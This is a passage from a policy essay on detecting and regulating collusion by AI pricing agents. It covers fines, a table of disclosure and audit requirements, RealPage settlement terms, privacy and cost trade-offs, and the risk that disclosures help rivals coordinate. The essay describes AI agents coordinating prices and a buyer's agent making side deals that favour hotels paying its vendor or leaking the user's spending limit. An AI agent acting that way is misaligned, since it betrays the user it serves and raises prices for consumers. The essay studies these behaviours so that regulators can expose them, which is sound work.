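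Real penalties take longer to arrive, so they have to be much larger. The CMA can fine a business up to 10 percent of its annual turnover. A shop that sells only drills and charges 2.05 gains about 31 percent of its turnover by colluding, so the maximum fine would take back only about four months of the gain. If the shop charged 1.60, the fine would take back about seven and a half months. Individuals can also face fines, disqualification as directors or criminal convictions, which may worry an owner more.

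Few institutions could run a system like the one in the experiment. A marketplace could, because it sees every sale and can deduct a fine from what it pays the seller. But if it takes a fixed percentage of each sale, it would earn about 20 percent more from the drill market at a price of 2.05 than at 1.33, so someone independent would have to make sure it enforced the rules.

### Which requirements would reveal which collusion

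| Requirement | Status | Tacit pricing | Agreed price | Side deal between opposing agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents identify their owner and vendor to each other | Proposal | No; may help rivals predict each other | Shows who sent a signed offer | Shows a shared vendor |
| Vendors tell consumers who pays them | Proposal | No | No | Shows fees, but not favours or a reward for closing |
| Sellers describe their tools and data to an authority | US bill; Greystar must name its tool | Shows which sellers to test | Shows pooled data, but not messages | No |
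| Vendors keep messages, prices and instructions | Proposal | Supplies data for a regret audit | Yes, if the agents wrote openly | Shows a leaked limit, but not what the vendor got for it |
| Tests before deployment | Proposal; the CMA advises some tests | Only with the partners and situations tested | Shows whether an agent accepts offers | Shows disloyalty more easily than coordination |
| Audits after deployment | Compulsory for RealPage | Yes, with good cost data and tests of price cuts | Yes, with either vendor's messages | Only across many deals |
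| Leniency and rewards | In force in the UK | No; nobody has an agreement to report | Yes, if a person knows of it | Rarely; the two sides aren't competitors |

An agreed price is the easiest form of collusion to expose, because any of several requirements would reveal it. Exposing a side deal between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent takes a combination of requirements. For example, an auditor could use fee disclosures to identify hotels that pay the traveller's vendor, then send test customers to see whether the traveller's agent bargains less hard with those hotels. The measures already in force barely cover such side deals, because they address collusion between competitors.

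Exposing tacit price coordination doesn't make it illegal. The law professor Eric Posner told a conference that he shared Judge Breyer's doubt that a court could order a workable remedy (MLex, 2026). The UK can partly address this through market investigations, which don't require proof of an agreement. A country without that power could still use audit results to decide where to limit repricing or change what sellers' agents can see. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that such changes can lower prices considerably.

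At the same conference, Elizabeth Odette, who chairs a task force of state antitrust enforcers, complained that some draft bills don't define algorithmic pricing properly. She thinks states and cities will have more success with laws for particular industries, such as housing. Such laws would also make audits easier to design, because an auditor could learn one industry's costs. However, a general-purpose agent can price both drills and hotel rooms, so laws for single industries would not cover many of its uses.

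### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Companies will object that audits expose trade secrets. Under the RealPage terms, the government can inspect the code at a chosen location, with confidentiality safeguards. Regret audits and controlled tests don't require the code. Sellers may be just as unwilling to reveal their costs, which a regret audit requires, but competition authorities already handle such figures in ordinary investigations.

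Privacy is a bigger concern for the traveller than for the shops. A full log of her agent's work would contain her spending limit, her travel plans and perhaps the reasons for her trip. *Institutional AI* also cites a warning from Ko and colleagues that harmless pieces of information from several agents can reveal something sensitive when combined. Auditors can avoid much of this risk by using test customers. If auditors need real logs, vendors can remove names and delete old records, but a detector that needs three months of evidence won't work if vendors delete the logs after 30 days.

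Small firms could struggle with the cost of disclosure and may not know the information they are asked for. The US bill exempts businesses with less than $5 million in revenue from telling customers about their algorithms, but not from answering the authorities. A wider exemption would be risky, because all four drill shops might qualify and still overcharge a whole town. Putting most of the burden on tool vendors makes more sense, because one vendor may serve thousands of merchants and already holds the instructions, data and logs. The shop would then only have to name its tool, as Greystar does.

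### Keeping disclosures from rivals

The most serious objection is that disclosures could help sellers collude, as published concrete prices appear to have done in Denmark. The US bill's notice to customers carries some of this risk, because competitors can read it too. A shop that learned which vendor supplied its rival's pricing tool might find the rival easier to predict. It would be safer to tell customers that an algorithm set the price and give the vendor's name only to the authorities.

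Delay is one possible safeguard. RealPage may train its models on competing landlords' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The rule is meant to keep current rents out of the models. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that 12 months is the most common lease length and that only about 7 percent of leases run longer. Drill prices can change every day, so they would go out of date much sooner. A record of how a rival's agent responds to price cuts stays useful for as long as the rival keeps the agent, so it needs protection for longer than price data.

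Delay also makes secret discounts harder to punish, though perhaps not enough to prevent collusion. Suppose a drill shop values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and its rivals discover its discounts only after a year. The shop gains about 0.15 a day during that year by undercutting them. If a one-year price war follows, it loses about 0.12 a day, so undercutting is still worthwhile. If the price war is permanent, the later losses outweigh the gain, so the shop is better off keeping the high price.

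Published averages can still reveal information about individual sellers' prices. If three drill shops charge 1.60 and one secretly charges 1.40, the average is 1.55, so each of the three can tell that another shop has cut its price. They can't tell which one, but under grim trigger they don't need to. In a market with only two sellers, each can work out the other's exact price from the average. The RealPage terms address this by generally forbidding the software to show landlords each other's nonpublic data in any form, even if the data are combined, anonymous or old.

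Giving the data only to a regulator is the strongest protection. Reports under the US bill would go to the Justice Department and the FTC, which could share them with the government's technical standards institute but not with the public. The RealPage monitor's findings stay within the executive branch unless they come up in legal proceedings or the law requires their release. But consumers and researchers then can't check whether the regulator acts on what it learns. The regulator could publish how many sellers it audited and how many failed in each industry, without naming sellers or releasing prices, so that outsiders could at least see whether it was conducting audits.
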